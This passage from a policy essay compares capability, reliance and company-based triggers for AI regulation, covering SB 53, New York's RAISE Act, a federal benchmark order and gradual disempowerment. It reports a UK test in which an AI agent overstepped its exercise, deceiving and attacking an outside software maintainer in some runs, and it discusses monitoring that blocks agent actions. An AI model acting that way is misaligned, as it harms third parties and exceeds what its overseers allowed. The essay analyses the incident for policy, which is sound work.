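That last phrase adds something like a reliance test to a capability law, and the test has a familiar weakness. If a tired user approves each step of a cyberattack without reading the requests, a developer could argue that a person was supervising the model. The attack might then fall outside this part of the definition, even though it would do its victims the same harm.

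The UK test shows how little SB 53 requires a developer to report. Mythos 5 is very probably a frontier model under the law, and Anthropic is large enough to have the full set of duties. But an incident is reportable as a critical safety incident only if it involves death, bodily injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, or a model that deceives its own developer to get round the developer's controls. The agent hurt nobody, and it deceived a software maintainer, not its developer. On this reading, Anthropic had no duty to report the incident, which became public because AISI and Anthropic chose to publish it.

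SB 53 also failed to cover an earlier hack involving OpenAI, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, told Pho this was a mistake. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed Wiener's stronger bill, SB 1047, in 2024.

In September 2026, amid alarm about these incidents, Newsom ordered state agencies to plan new safety rules that revive parts of the vetoed bill (LAist, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). The agencies had until 16 November to make recommendations on compulsory independent checks, auditors inside the companies, emergency shutdown and wider incident reporting (Moses, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, 2026). The state announced its next steps on 18 November (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework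 is getting even stronger*, 2026). SB 53 has not changed, and most new duties would need another law.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. After amendments in March 2026, it has the same compute and revenue thresholds as SB 53 and a very similar list of reportable incidents, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Developers must report an incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and a repeat violation can carry a penalty of up to $3 million. The shorter deadline would not have affected the UK test, because New York also counts deception only when a model deceives its developer. Illinois has also passed a frontier law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

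### Federal access before release

The US government measures capability directly. Under Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, national security agencies must build a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities. Developers may then ask whether an unreleased model qualifies for the government's framework, as Reddy explains in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*. The framework gives the government access to models that qualify up to 30 days before release.

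The order states that it authorises no "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting", as quoted in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls the result a "de facto involuntary licensing" regime.

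A benchmark has an advantage over a compute threshold because a test of hacking can catch a small, efficient model that is good at hacking even if it was trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. Just Security calls the benchmark a sturdy foundation for reviewing models, but regrets that the administration did not make the review binding.

The secrecy is harder to defend. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Outsiders therefore don't know which models it covers or whether developers may still share models with foreign governments, two of the questions Conner (2026) lists in *The Many Open Questions*. The answer to the second could determine whether AISI can keep testing American models before release. The non-profit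 Protect Democracy is suing for information about the framework, according to Allen (2026) in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*.

As under New York City's hiring law, outsiders can't verify coverage, but here the government holds the missing information instead of the employer. A developer also can't plan a release with much confidence if it has to ask officials whether its own model qualifies.

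The benchmark would not have predicted the UK incident, either. It measures whether a model can break into a system, but in July the problem was that an agent attacked someone outside its task. Mythos 5 overstepped in 21% of its runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 3%, although both were capable enough for the government to restrict their release or that of a closely related model. The comparison is rough because the runs were not independent, as some agents used material that earlier ones had left online.

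### What capability scores leave out

The same test also supports an argument for reliance triggers. On a sealed network, Mythos 5 would have had the same hacking ability but could not have contacted the maintainer. How much damage a model can do depends partly on what people connect it to and what they let it decide, and neither appears in a benchmark score or a count of training operations.

A fixed compute threshold covers more models every year, but it can also start to miss dangerous ones, because better methods let developers reach the same ability with less computing power. Suppose the amount needed halves every year, and a dangerous ability takes 2 × 10^26 operations today. In two years it would take 5 × 10^25, and a company could build a model with that ability without being subject to SB 53.

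California's lawmakers foresaw this and wrote in the act that smaller companies' models may need more legislation later. But they removed a power that would have let the attorney general adjust who counts as a covered developer, according to a bill analysis by the California Assembly. Instead, the state's technology department must recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but the legislature doesn't have to adopt them.

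Supporters of reliance triggers can add that weak systems do a great deal of harm when many people trust them. The software behind Cigna's batch denials only matched codes on a list. Suppose a simple screening tool wrongly refuses 1% of 10 million loan applications, and each refusal costs the applicant $15,000. The total loss of $1.5 billion would exceed SB 53's threshold for a catastrophe, but it would not count as one because it comes from 100,000 separate refusals and the tool is not a frontier model.

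### Many small delegations

A reliance test might catch each of those 100,000 refusals, since each is a decision about a person. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger loss that the test would miss even if every deployer obeyed the law.

Their argument starts from two reasons that economies, governments and cultures serve people's interests as well as they do. People control them deliberately, such as by voting and choosing what to buy, and these institutions need people to function. Firms need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and a culture needs people to make and pass on its ideas. A government that mistreats its citizens too badly risks losing the labour and cooperation it depends on.

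If AI can do most of this work better and more cheaply, institutions need people less. A company that keeps humans in charge of its decisions may lose business to one that doesn't, so each has a reason to delegate more to AI. People's losses of influence reinforce each other. For example, as people earn a smaller share of income, they have less money to influence politics with, and governments that collect most of their tax from AI companies have less reason to listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in a permanent loss of human influence, without any AI system seizing power or even disobeying its users.

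Suppose a city council makes 100 kinds of decisions, from repairing roads to awarding housing, and each year starts using AI to propose the answers in six more of them. A trained official still reads each file and has the authority to change the result. After ten years, AI proposes the answers in 60 kinds of decisions, and officials accept nearly all of them. All 60 kinds could pass California's test of human involvement.

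By then, the staff who used to do the work have retired, their successors have learned the job from the AI's drafts, and the budget allows five minutes per case. An official can still overturn any single decision, but if voters elected a council that wanted to take all 60 back, it would need hundreds of experienced people the city no longer has. A test that checks only whether a reviewer could reject a given output today can't detect that the city has lost the ability to reject all of them together.

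Capability triggers don't detect it either. The council may have used 60 modest products, none of them near a compute threshold.

Critics can reply that delegating work is not the same as losing power. Shareholders leave nearly every decision to managers and can still dismiss them. If AI systems reliably do what people want, people could also use them to spot a loss of influence, explain it to voters and organise against it. This objection is serious because the argument depends on people failing to act on an obvious problem despite having very capable assistants. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that competition can push everyone towards an outcome nobody wants. A council might see the danger clearly and still delegate to compete with neighbours that have lower taxes.

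Another objection is that people will still own the companies and hold the votes, however little they work. That would protect them as long as governments keep enforcing property and voting rights, but governments may enforce those rights partly because they need the people who hold them. Machines have replaced much human labour since 1800 while voting rights spread and living standards rose, but those machines still needed people to run them.

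The mechanism seems plausible, but nobody knows how strong it is or how fast it would work. Better measurements would help, and Kulveit and colleagues recommend tracking human influence across the economy, culture and politics. A government could begin by counting, each year, how many kinds of decisions its own agencies could still make without AI. It could test that count by switching off the AI software in one department for a week.

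### Regulating the company

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes triggering regulation by the characteristics of the company rather than by the model or its use. The law would apply, for instance, to a company that spends a very large amount each year on AI research and development. Financial regulators already treat banks this way, supervising the whole institution as well as its individual products.

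The main advantage of regulating the company is that many of the risks aren't tied to any one finished model. A company may store valuable research secrets, use an unreleased model to write its code, or give outside testers a version without safeguards. A supervisor of the company could examine these risks without first settling which model counts as frontier or when its training ended. A trigger based on the company's spending would also still work if techniques change, since a company at the frontier will probably spend heavily, whether on training models or on running them for longer.

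SB 53's revenue threshold, which lawmakers raised from $100 million to $500 million, is already a weak form of this idea. But revenue is a poor measure of a developer's importance. A new laboratory that has raised $3 billion, earns $50 million a year and trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations would have to report critical incidents under SB 53, but not publish a safety framework. A trigger based on research spending would put it under the same rules as its larger rivals.

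Entity-based regulation can miss a small company that cheaply copies a frontier model's abilities, or anyone who downloads a capable model and removes its safeguards. It also doesn't help people when a bank or employer uses simpler software to reject them. In the UK test, it would have covered Anthropic, which could have set conditions for outside testers, but a government institute ran the agent.

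### Capability and authority in one grid

The grid below separates a system's capability from its delegated authority, meaning what people have asked or allowed it to decide for them.

| | Little delegated authority | Much delegated authority |
|---|---|---|
| **High capability** | Claude Mythos 5 in the UK test | Claude Code with automatic approval switched on |
| **Low capability** | Hunspell, a free spell-checker | SCHUFA's credit score |

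Mythos 5 had permission only to solve an exercise, whereas Claude Code in this mode can change a company's software without asking. SCHUFA's score is simple by comparison, but German banks refuse loans because of it.

The next table shows which triggers cover each system.

| System | Capability trigger, as in SB 53 | Reliance trigger, as in the laws on decisions about people | Entity trigger, based on AI spending |
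|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 in the UK test | Covered, but no duty to report the incident | Missed | Covers Anthropic |
| Claude Code with automatic approval | Covered if it runs on a frontier model | Usually missed | Covers Anthropic |
| SCHUFA's credit score | Missed | Covered | Missed |
| Hunspell | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

Existing reliance triggers do worse than the grid suggests. They miss Claude Code, even though its users give it a lot of authority, because changing software is not normally a decision about a person. The grid also has a gap, since Mythos 5 had little authority but wide access, and that access put a stranger at risk.

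A legislature could regulate only systems that have both high capability and much authority. This would cost little because few systems qualify, but it would miss the best-documented case on each side, the UK test and the credit score. If the law instead required at least one of the two, it would cover everything in the grid except the spell-checker.

The cost of the broader version depends mostly on whether everyone it covers has the same duties. California's privacy agency estimated that its rules on automated decisions would cost 5,233 firms $448 million over ten years. If eight frontier developers each spent $5 million a year on safety frameworks, tests and reports, that would add $400 million over ten years, for a total of about $850 million with the two sets of duties kept separate. If the legislature wrote one set of duties for everyone, and each of the 5,233 firms also had to spend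 $5 million a year, the total would be about $262 billion.

Separate duties for the developer and the deployer leave a gap that neither may feel responsible for. A lender that builds its loan software on a frontier model may know nothing about the model's tendency to overstep, and the developer may not know that its model is refusing loans. A combined law could require the developer to share its test findings with the lender, and the lender to report serious incidents to the developer.

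Regulation based on reliance would also need a rule about access for cases like the UK test. AISI now requires its testers to justify internet access, and is adding monitoring that can block an agent's actions during a test. Its old monitoring raised the alarm on 28 July, three days after the first unsanctioned action. A law could require both of anyone who runs a highly capable agent with its safeguards off, including governments. That would cost each tester some money and make some tests less realistic, but very few organisations have access to such models.
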